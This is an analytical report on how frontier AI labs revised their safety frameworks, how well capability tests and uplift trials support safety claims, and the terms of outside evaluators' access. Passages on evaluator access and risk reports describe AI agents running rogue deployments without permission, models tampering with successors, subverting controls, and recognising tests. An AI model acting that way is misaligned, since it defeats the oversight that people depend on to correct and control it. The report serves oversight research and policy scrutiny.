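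On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive announced a different kind of rule, a 14-day delay after training each model that advances the frontier. During that time, Anthropic will not use the model for research on making future AI more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that the delay could grow over time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued for slowing AI development but called stopping or pausing it "both infeasible and undesirable".

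The waiting period applies regardless of dangerous-capability test results or what rivals do, so Anthropic can't avoid it by reinterpreting a threshold. But it is short, and Anthropic adopted it as an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared the danger to driving in fog near the Grand Canyon and judged that Amodei was offering to slow from 90 km/h to 85. Anthropic also plans a policy framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

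### OpenAI and the conduct of rivals

OpenAI published its first framework in December 2023. According to AGORA's summary, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, OpenAI would release a model only if its risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and would continue developing one only if that risk was "high" or lower.

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April 2025, replaced this scale with two capability levels. A model at High needs safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk before release, and a model at Critical also needs them during development. The old score already took safeguards into account, so OpenAI could release a highly capable model with good enough safeguards under either version. The change was therefore smaller than Fortune (2025) suggested when it presented it as the end of OpenAI's refusal to release anything above "medium risk".

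The clause on rivals was a bigger change. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) reported that OpenAI might "adjust" its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protections. OpenAI promised that it would first confirm that the risk had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. These conditions make it harder for OpenAI to weaken its safeguards unnoticed, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them. Anthropic's current policy has a stronger internal check. If a comparison with rivals plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the risk report must be approved by both Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors.

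OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) justified the update as providing a sharper focus on the most important risks and clearer guidance on how to evaluate and manage them. A critical commentary, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, noted that the update came right before OpenAI released o3. Three months later, OpenAI treated a model as High in biology for the first time, so it had changed the rules before that threshold applied but when its models were already close to it.

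The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside review, called the new version clearly better, partly because it covered misaligned models used inside the company. But it also called the new version "totally inadequate" because the framework did not specify how sure OpenAI had to be that a safeguard worked.

OpenAI also removed persuasion from the risks it tracked, and relied on its terms of service and monitoring to address political manipulation. In May of the following year, OpenAI (2026) published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit California's law and the European code. It includes risk tiers for harmful manipulation, one of the four dangers the code covers. Legal requirements seem to have led OpenAI to restore a category it had dropped from its own policy. But having two documents may make it harder to establish which of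 OpenAI's promises a court could enforce. Anthropic also addresses California's legal definitions in separate compliance documents.

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced on 18 August, before Astra's release, that the model might meet the threshold for Critical, the top level, in cybersecurity.

### Google DeepMind's tighter rules

Google DeepMind committed to less at the start, so it had less to retract later. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) presented the first version of the company's framework on 17 May 2024. That version set Critical Capability Levels for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*. If a model reached a warning level before safeguards were ready, the company would pause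 development or deployment, or take other steps to keep the model from becoming dangerous without safeguards in place.

Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, published in February 2025, added the risk of models deceiving their developers. It also said that if a model reached a critical level and posed a serious unmitigated risk to public safety, "we aim to share information" with governments (Google DeepMind, 2025). This was a stated intention, with no deadline or named recipient. The framework presented some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would do little good unless other developers adopted them too. A year later, Anthropic centred its own policy on this distinction between a company's own safeguards and its recommendations for the industry.

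In September 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) widened the range of risks that Google's rules cover. Harmful manipulation was among the additions, five months after OpenAI had dropped persuasion. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported a new emphasis on applying safeguards before a model crosses a dangerous level. Google tightened its rules after reporting that, in its tests, Gemini 2.5 models had reached warning levels for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological weapons.

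The current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* came out on 17 April 2026. The analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls it an improvement, mainly because of a new type of capability level and a higher security standard. It also calls the new governance section thin and says the framework still depends on internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders. On its website, Google DeepMind promises to prepare plans to "ensure severe risks are mitigated when such capability levels are attained".

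### Moved goalposts or corrected mistakes

Many of these revisions came shortly before or after a model approached a threshold. This timing is consistent with both honest correction and self-serving revision, because a badly written rule may cause no trouble until somebody has to apply it. Whether the revisions loosened or tightened the rules is more informative.

Companies mostly tightened their rules on reporting, review and the range of risks they consider, but mostly loosened the rules that could stop them from building or releasing a model. Google DeepMind's 2025 revision is the clearest exception. If the early thresholds had simply been inaccurate, one would expect corrections to make it harder to proceed about as often as they made it easier. The record supports the charge that companies relaxed their promises to pause so that they could proceed. Honest correction explains the changes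 to testing methods well, because the first policies included numbers that nobody knew how to calculate.

Critics gave Anthropic some credit for making the change in public. The commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argued that openly giving up a commitment shows more integrity than silently breaking it later. But promises do not constrain a company that gives up each one before having to keep it, even if it does so openly.

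The new reporting rules have had some effect. In its first report under the rewritten policy, Anthropic argued that the risk from automated research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

No outsider had to approve any of the changes. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose revisions, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group makes recommendations, and the company's leaders decide.

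### What the documents leave out

A changelog gives the reason a company chose to publish. It does not include the drafts that managers rejected or show whether anyone on the board objected. A company might also have held back a model because of its policy without saying so publicly. The policy would then have worked, but no version of it would show that.

Even people with access can share only part of what they saw. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. The redacted material included forecasts for future models, and Anthropic later relied partly on its expectations for such models when it announced that it had met the threshold.

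Some of the missing evidence exists inside Anthropic. Its staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, and its board receives quarterly updates on these reports. The reports could show how employees understood the rules while applying them, but Anthropic has no obligation to publish them.

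## Studies of whether the tests support the safety claims

A frontier safety policy takes effect only when someone decides that a test result puts a model above or below a threshold. Several researchers have checked whether the published results justify those decisions. They have more often found that a company's reassurances were poorly supported than that they were false.

### What companies published in 2025

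Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs a website that tracks AI companies' safety practices, reviewed the test reports of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in 2025. He concluded that most of them did not support the claim that the models lacked dangerous abilities. He mainly objected that the companies gave scores without explaining why those scores implied safety, or what score would have changed their minds.

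OpenAI reported four tests of its o3 model's biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. The model scored close to the ceiling on one and matched or clearly beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI wrote that its models were on the cusp of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, but it did not explain why it judged that o3 had not yet reached that point.

Google DeepMind published Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores for comparison. Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4 might have dangerous biological abilities and that the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 did not. It listed thresholds for many tests, but mostly did not explain what the thresholds meant or which tests had led to its decision. For an earlier model, Anthropic had written that one set of biology questions had become so easy that it could no longer rule anything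 out. It used the same questions for Claude 4 without repeating the warning.

The cybersecurity claims had similar gaps. OpenAI argued that its models did too poorly on professional-level hacking puzzles to be dangerous, although its Deep Research system solved 70% of them. Stein-Perlman thought Google DeepMind's cyber scores were low enough to suggest safety, but the company did not say what result would have worried it.

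He also suspected that the companies were not getting their models to perform as well as they could. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic scored 0.21 with one version of Claude Sonnet and 0.24 with the next. METR had already scored 0.51 with the older version. Anthropic noted that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's but did not explain the gap. Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on its only test of AI research, then recalculated with several attempts allowed and got about 0.72.

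Stein-Perlman acknowledged that he had cherry-picked these examples of weak elicitation, because outsiders could not see enough to check systematically. One reader defended Anthropic's high thresholds, arguing that a good score overstates a model's usefulness because tests leave out the long memory and continuous learning that real projects demand. Anthropic's later system card for Mythos Preview answers part of the criticism, because it gives the cutoffs for the expert ratings and the virology trial.

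### Why a failed attempt proves so little

Even with better explanations, a low score would not show that a model lacks an ability. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that tests can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper one. A model that exploits a software flaw in a test can exploit flaws of that kind. If a model fails the test, someone else might still get it to succeed with better tools, further training or a different prompt.

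Their example is CyberSecEval 2, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of one common type of flaw. Project Naptime later gave the same model better tools and instructions, and the model exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts.

Even when elicitation is good, testers can miss a dangerous capability by chance. Suppose a model fails a dangerous task in all 30 independent tries. If its true success rate is p, the chance of 30 failures is (1 − p)³⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 9.5%. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the success rate is no higher than about 9.5%. At that rate, someone who tried ten times would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, since 1 − (1 − 0.095)¹⁰ ≈ 0.63.

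Lowering the limit to 1% would take 299 failures in a row, and even at a 1% success rate, someone with 100 tries would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. How much this matters depends on the threat. A hacker can run a model hundreds of times and often see at once whether an attack worked, whereas someone following a laboratory protocol may need weeks to discover that it was wrong. The calculation also assumes that the attacker gets no more out of the model than the testers did, and the Naptime result casts doubt on that assumption.

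Barnett and Thiergart accept that testers with an unrestricted model could in principle support a claim of safety against misuse by outsiders. But the claim also depends on nobody stealing the model, and they considered the companies' security far too weak to stop a determined state. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report gives another reason for doubt, listing as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

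### Safety scores that measure general ability

In 2024 Ren and colleagues asked whether high scores on tests that supposedly measure safety reflect anything apart from a model's general ability.

They began with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 general benchmarks, which covered subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common-sense reasoning. They put the scores in a table, B, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and rescaled every column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Next they used principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the weighted combination of columns along which the rows differ most. This combination, PC₁, accounted for about 71% of the variation among the models. Applying its weights to a model's row gives one general score:

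capability score of model i = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

Mixtral 8x22B, one of the stronger models in the sample, scored 4.85, while the very small Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56. Ren and colleagues then rescored each safety benchmark so that a higher number always meant a safer model, and compared its ranking of the models with the ranking by capability:

capabilities correlation = Spearman correlation of (capability score, safety score) across models

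A Spearman correlation of 100% means two rankings are identical, and −100% means one reverses the other. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low. For comparison, the general benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average.

| Benchmark | What a high score is supposed to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
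| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | It gives answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats social groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human Jailbreaks | It resists tricks people use to get around its refusals | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | It does not simply repeat the user's view | −66.8% |
| WMDP, chemical | It lacks knowledge useful for chemical weapons | −81.1% |
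| WMDP, cyber | It lacks knowledge useful for cyberattacks | −86.0% |
| WMDP, biological | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the safety benchmarks mostly tracked general capability. A company could raise its score on one of these by training a larger model, then present the increase as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues pointed to a part of BBQ, a test for bias, on which scores have a 76.8% correlation with general capability. BBQ's designers had presented that part as a question-answering check, but Google DeepMind reported it as a safety result.

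The scoring method could matter as much as the subject being tested. Ren and colleagues compared two measures of calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Across language models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while the other measure had a 20.1% correlation. A company that chose the Brier score could appear to have improved its model's calibration when it had only made the model more accurate.

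Ren and colleagues concluded that dangerous-capability tests, by contrast, are generally not prone to safety-washing. One such test, WMDP, is a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks. Ren and colleagues counted right answers against a model, so the strong negative correlations between WMDP scores and general capability mean that more capable models tend to answer more of the questions correctly. Such tests are meant to track capability, so a company can't make a larger model look safer by reporting more right answers.

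Companies instead have an incentive to get a low score, which they can do by putting less effort into elicitation, or to interpret a high score generously. The correlation also raises doubt about what the questions add, since a weapons quiz that ranks models almost exactly as general benchmarks do may measure little that is specific to weapons.

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, compared 210 safety benchmarks with practice in safety engineering, where engineers judge a risk by both the likelihood and the severity of the harm. They found that 79% of the benchmarks relied on pass-or-fail rates and 81% tested only for risks their designers already knew about. Thirty-six distinguished between more and less serious harms, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their scale. About a third stated which risks they left out.

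One of their recommendations is to weight a model's failures by how often people make the request in question:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries

They applied this to Claude 3 Haiku, an older model. It refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm, which made up 0.05% of real queries, so the formula gives about one failure to refuse per 100,000 queries. It refused 84.8% of requests for sexual content, which made up 5.93% of queries, and the formula gives about 900. (Yu and colleagues list a much lower figure for sexual content, which does not follow from their own inputs.)

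The method suits common harms better than catastrophic ones. Few people try to make a biological weapon, so the formula would return a number close to zero, even though the tests exist because a single success could kill so many people.

### From virology questions to the laboratory

Biology offers the best chance to compare models' test scores with what people can do with their help. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues noted in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) that leading models already outperformed experts on benchmarks of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. If those scores translated directly into practical help, novices with a model should do much better than novices without one.

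AI models do help novices with biology tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices with AI models averaged 27.7% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of specialist questions, compared with 5.1% for novices who had only the internet. Across all the tasks, it reports that AI made novices 4.16 times as accurate. This appears to be a ratio of odds, because accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is closer to three and a half times. The exception was a long-form virology test, on which the two groups did about equally well.

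Hong and colleagues ran a randomised laboratory trial to test whether AI helps novices do biological work. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked on five tasks over 39 four-hour sessions. Together, the tasks modelled the work of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The trial randomly assigned 77 participants to use both the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the models' usual safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet. Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks, and the people who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

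Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core sequence of tasks. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant. Among the 128 participants who attended regularly, AI users were significantly more likely to succeed at one task, growing cells (80% compared with 63%). They also tended to get further through the tasks they did not finish.

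So few people completed the sequence that the main comparison could easily have missed a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues therefore combined the results from all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

The participants' accounts help explain why the benefit was small. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and AI users thought less of the models at the end than they had near the start. The models gave usable instructions for routine procedures, but when a task called for specific designs and materials, they often made mistakes that a novice would struggle to notice.

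How reassuring the trial is depends on how much uplift would be worrying. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) define uplift as a ratio, U, of people's performance with AI to their performance without it. They recommend choosing the smallest value of U that would matter for safety before a trial begins, and give fivefold as an example. The top of the range that Hong and colleagues found is well below five, so their trial is good evidence that models from mid-2025 did not help novices that much, but it does not rule out a doubling. Whether a doubling is tolerable is a judgement about how much risk the public should bear. Jasanoff saw agencies present this kind of question as a scientific one.

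Vaccaro and colleagues argue that missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm. They want trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting an effect of the chosen size. If a trial finds no significant difference, they want researchers to test whether any remaining effect is small enough to ignore. Most earlier trials fell far short of these standards. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists studies that found no uplift with 15 teams, with 30 experts, and with eight people in a laboratory. It also lists a trial that measured an uplift of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4, the two models that Anthropic placed on opposite sides of its threshold.

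The AI developer Reflection described another small trial in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026). Novices used either Reflection's new model, Beam, or an existing model, Kimi K3, to plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, without knowing which model they were using. Graders checked the plans for 14 elements that a workable plan would need. Reflection disclosed that the results were not statistically significant and that nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. The comparison could show only whether Beam added to the danger from a model that people could already use. Reflection has started laboratory trials for more capable models.

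Novices may also be the wrong people to study. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, suggests that people with basic university training in biology could gain more from AI because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Hong and colleagues found no sign that experience changed the effect of AI, but they could check this on only one task, and few of their participants had much experience.

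Automation may make a person's manual skill less important. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on three computer-based biology tasks, and every agent beat the median expert on all three. One task was to write code for a laboratory robot. In three experiments, Liu and colleagues ran scripts from OpenAI's o4-mini-high on a real robot, which assembled DNA with the expected sequences. The students in the laboratory trial had to do this kind of work by hand.

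### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

A risk report gives an outside reviewer more to check than a list of scores does, because the company has to set out its argument. METR published reviews of parts of Anthropic's risk reports in May, October and November 2026. Each time, it agreed that the risk in question was low or very low, but it had serious objections to how Anthropic had reached or presented its conclusions.

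The May review examined Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about the use of its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the framing was poor. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. METR also found that Anthropic's argument left out the possibility that AI could speed up AI research substantially before automating it completely.

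METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of what people had learned after the model's release, including from METR's own tests. Nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated research in a key field. METR kept its verdict on the evidence in an updated review that anticipated Anthropic's corrections.

In March, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had been generally clear in presenting its evidence on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, though more analysis would help in some places.

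The October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), concerned models that might pursue harmful goals of their own. Anthropic had argued in its August report that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody had noticed. It had also argued that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from the milder problems it knew about.

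Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was also that the risk was low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly light and drew only on Anthropic's internal report. But if they are right, the main reason to think the risk is low weakens as models become more capable.

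By November the argument was about whether Anthropic's models had reached the threshold for automated research, a doubling of the pace of progress. Anthropic said in its August report that they were below it, while METR thought they had plausibly crossed it by 15 July.

The public and private versions of the August report differed in emphasis. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version described AI as making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR, which calculated 1.97, suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". According to SiliconANGLE, Anthropic did warn in the public version that it was less confident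 than before that it was under the threshold.

METR's companion study of research at Anthropic suggests why a yes-or-no answer was so fragile. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports the study's main estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. The threshold lies well inside that range. Much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and METR wrote that researchers at both organisations were significantly uncertain about it.

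People outside Anthropic had less evidence to judge by. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at released models could argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump with the Mythos models. The acceleration became clear when METR included unreleased Anthropic models.

METR twice told readers that Anthropic's evidence was not good enough to reassure them, whereas a ritual should produce reassurance. A sceptic could describe these reviews as approval with reservations, since METR never disputed that the overall risk was low.

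### What imperfect tests have warned of

Dangerous-capability tests can be useful even if a low score does not prove safety. Despite their doubts, Barnett and Thiergart accept that a success shows conclusively what a model did, and that safeguards must at least be adequate for that. They also think results can give companies and governments shared evidence to argue from. On this view, a test can mark the latest point at which somebody has to act, though waiting for it may mean acting too late.

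Cybersecurity tests give the most direct evidence of a dangerous capability. In testing, Mythos Preview found and exploited previously unknown flaws in software, which is close to carrying out a real attack. Evaluators therefore didn't have to argue that a quiz or a written plan was a good substitute for one.

The biological tests have a more mixed record. OpenAI warned in 2025 that its models were close to being able to help novices, and within months it treated a later model as having High biological capability. Both judgements came from the same company, so the second does not independently confirm the first. The laboratory trial suggests that anyone who relied on benchmark scores alone in mid-2025 would have overestimated how much the models helped novices. Overestimating is the safer error for a warning system, but the resulting safeguards could block legitimate research.

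Automated AI research is the hardest case for those who defend the evaluations. Barnett and Thiergart had cautioned in 2024 that early warnings work only if milder abilities appear well before dangerous ones and evaluators check often enough to notice. In May 2026 METR warned that Anthropic's argument left out the possibility that AI could speed up research without fully automating it. Anthropic was measuring that speed-up by August, and the figures were close enough to a doubling that METR questioned Anthropic's conclusion that its models were below the threshold. The measurements did give a warning, but if the models had crossed the threshold by mid-July, as METR thinks plausible, that conclusion was already wrong when Anthropic reported it in August.

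## The terms on which outside evaluators get access

METR could question Anthropic's conclusion about automated research only because Anthropic had let it read the private version of the August report. Outside evaluators usually depend on the companies they evaluate for this kind of access. The company supplies the model and the data and has a say in what the evaluator may publish, and the agreements between the two show who controls what the public learns.

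### Short tests by invitation

Until recently, companies typically invited evaluators to test a nearly finished model briefly before its release, under a confidentiality agreement. Some companies also controlled publication. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that earlier arrangements required METR to submit certain evaluation reports for the company's review and approval. METR also tried to correct the belief that it officially oversaw all the leading companies and would speak up if it found anything really concerning.

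METR has published some of its confidentiality rules, as they stood in February 2026. Staff referred to an unreleased model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", even when both people knew which model it was. They could use only public information when commenting on a company. METR warned them that even confirming it lacked access to something could give information away. New staff practised answering sensitive questions in mock interviews.

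A company would be unlikely to share an unreleased model with testers who talked about it freely. But these confidentiality rules also meant that a METR employee who saw something worrying in a private test could not discuss it publicly unless METR published it, so METR's silence was not evidence that a model was safe.

Evaluators had other objections to the short final test. Apollo Research argued that a model can do serious damage inside the company long before release, for example by tampering with its successor. The break-in at Hugging Face arose from an internal test, well before outside evaluators would normally have had access. The danger also depends on company procedures that a test of the model alone cannot reveal, such as whether monitoring covers every use of the model. Models may also recognise that they are being tested.

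### A pilot with four companies

In early 2026 METR tried a more open arrangement with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and told METR in confidence how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which non-public information METR could reveal. METR then wrote a public report that did not need the companies' approval. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

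METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not make it very hard to stop. A company would not choose to advertise this finding.

METR was frank about the compromises it made. A company could quietly leave the pilot at any point before approving the release of its information. It could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about itself, and METR told readers only when it judged the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. It explained that its work relied on strong relationships with the companies. A reader commented below the summary that the evaluator needs this relationship more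 than the company needs to be evaluated.

The most serious of these compromises was letting companies drop out silently. A company that disliked what METR was finding could have left, and the public would have seen only the results for those that stayed. METR stood by its conclusions but wanted clearer standards of disclosure for future assessments.

### The pledges of September 2026

In September, in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called for much deeper access. He wanted every frontier company to give "ongoing, employee-like access" to evaluators embedded inside it. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both finished models and the processes that train them. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Sam Altman, OpenAI's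 chief executive, made a matching pledge on 12 September.

Six days later, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations published an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and people from METR, Transluce and SecureBio, all signing in a personal capacity. They wanted evaluators to have full editorial control, direct contact with the company's board, and the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk work. They also wanted companies to bring in several organisations, let them say where they disagree, and protect evaluators from lawsuits, loss of funding and other retaliation for unflattering findings.

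The letter's signatories accepted that companies would need to redact some material, but they wanted a time limit on the process and wanted redactions allowed only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. Because they wrote these conditions before either company had announced its terms, the letter is a useful standard for judging those terms.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

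Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR. The team's six members have company hardware and office space, and can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk team, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto what the team publishes. The company can, however, require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

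Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Evaluators are supposed to examine this material and give the public their evidence and reasoned conclusions. Besides METR, Anthropic works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early discussions with Hugging Face. These other evaluators get less access and more limited publishing rights than METR.

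OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The four organizations get access to "some of the same internal resources" as OpenAI's researchers, depending on what each assessment needs. At Anthropic, METR's team can in principle follow a problem from one system to another. At OpenAI, METR's first assessment covers a single training run, the company's largest so far to use reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. METR chooses what to look for in that run, but a problem in a different run would be outside the assessment's scope.

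Under an agreement with OpenAI, Apollo Research will examine whether models try to subvert the people and systems controlling them. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo calls its right to explain the conditions and limits of its work an essential part of the agreement. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

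Apollo Research also accepted an unusual restriction on publishing what it learns in conversation. If an OpenAI engineer mentions that a monitoring system missed a week of activity, for example, Apollo Research may publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. The rule guards against errors, since one employee may be mistaken or know only some of the facts. It also lets OpenAI keep a true but awkward statement out of the report by declining to confirm it, although Apollo Research can then tell readers that OpenAI declined.

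Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will instead share its findings mainly with OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve their models. It will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked a lot like contract work.

The table compares these terms with the older ones. All the arrangements are voluntary.

| Arrangement | Scope | Duration | Right to publish | Redaction | Who can end it |
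|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older tests by invitation | A nearly finished model | Short, before release | Companies had to approve some reports | Part of the company's review | The company, by not inviting the evaluator again |
| METR's pilot with four companies | Best internal models; private information on their use and monitoring | 16 February to 16 March 2026 | No company approval of the public report | Any non-public information about the company | Any company, silently, before approving its disclosures |
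| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools and systems, close to the access of the company's risk team | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | No company veto | Certain sensitive findings | No law stops Anthropic from withdrawing access |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Subversion by models in training, tests and internal use | Four months | Two public reports | Confidential information, but not merely for being unfavourable | Lapses unless OpenAI agrees to continue |
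| METR at OpenAI | One large training run; a test of monitoring provisionally agreed | First phase | Publishes independently | Confidential information; OpenAI can request a delay | No law requires OpenAI to continue |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Alignment and safeguards, within an agreed scope | First phase | Publishes independently | Confidential information; OpenAI can request a delay | No law requires OpenAI to continue |
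| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysis of model internals during training | First phase | Publishes some findings; mainly serves OpenAI staff | Confidential information; OpenAI can request a delay | No law requires OpenAI to continue |

Anthropic's terms for METR come closer than OpenAI's to the open letter's standard on access. Mowshowitz welcomed OpenAI's choice of evaluators and noted that the company had made its agreements with them voluntarily. He thought the agreements plausibly satisfied the White House Accord, but not Altman's pledge of employee-level access. OpenAI described them as a first phase, so it could still widen them.

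### The redactions in METR's November assessment

METR had been working inside Anthropic for two months when the company announced the new terms. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models.

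For the resulting assessment of how fast AI research was accelerating, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended significantly on what was missing. Both used their rights. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but not most of its best evidence for them. It added a table showing which important evidence it could discuss and which it could not. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

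Readers could still learn a good deal. METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of a combined benchmark index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from every developer gave 1.4, and METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of its rivals. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but called this judgement substantially uncertain.

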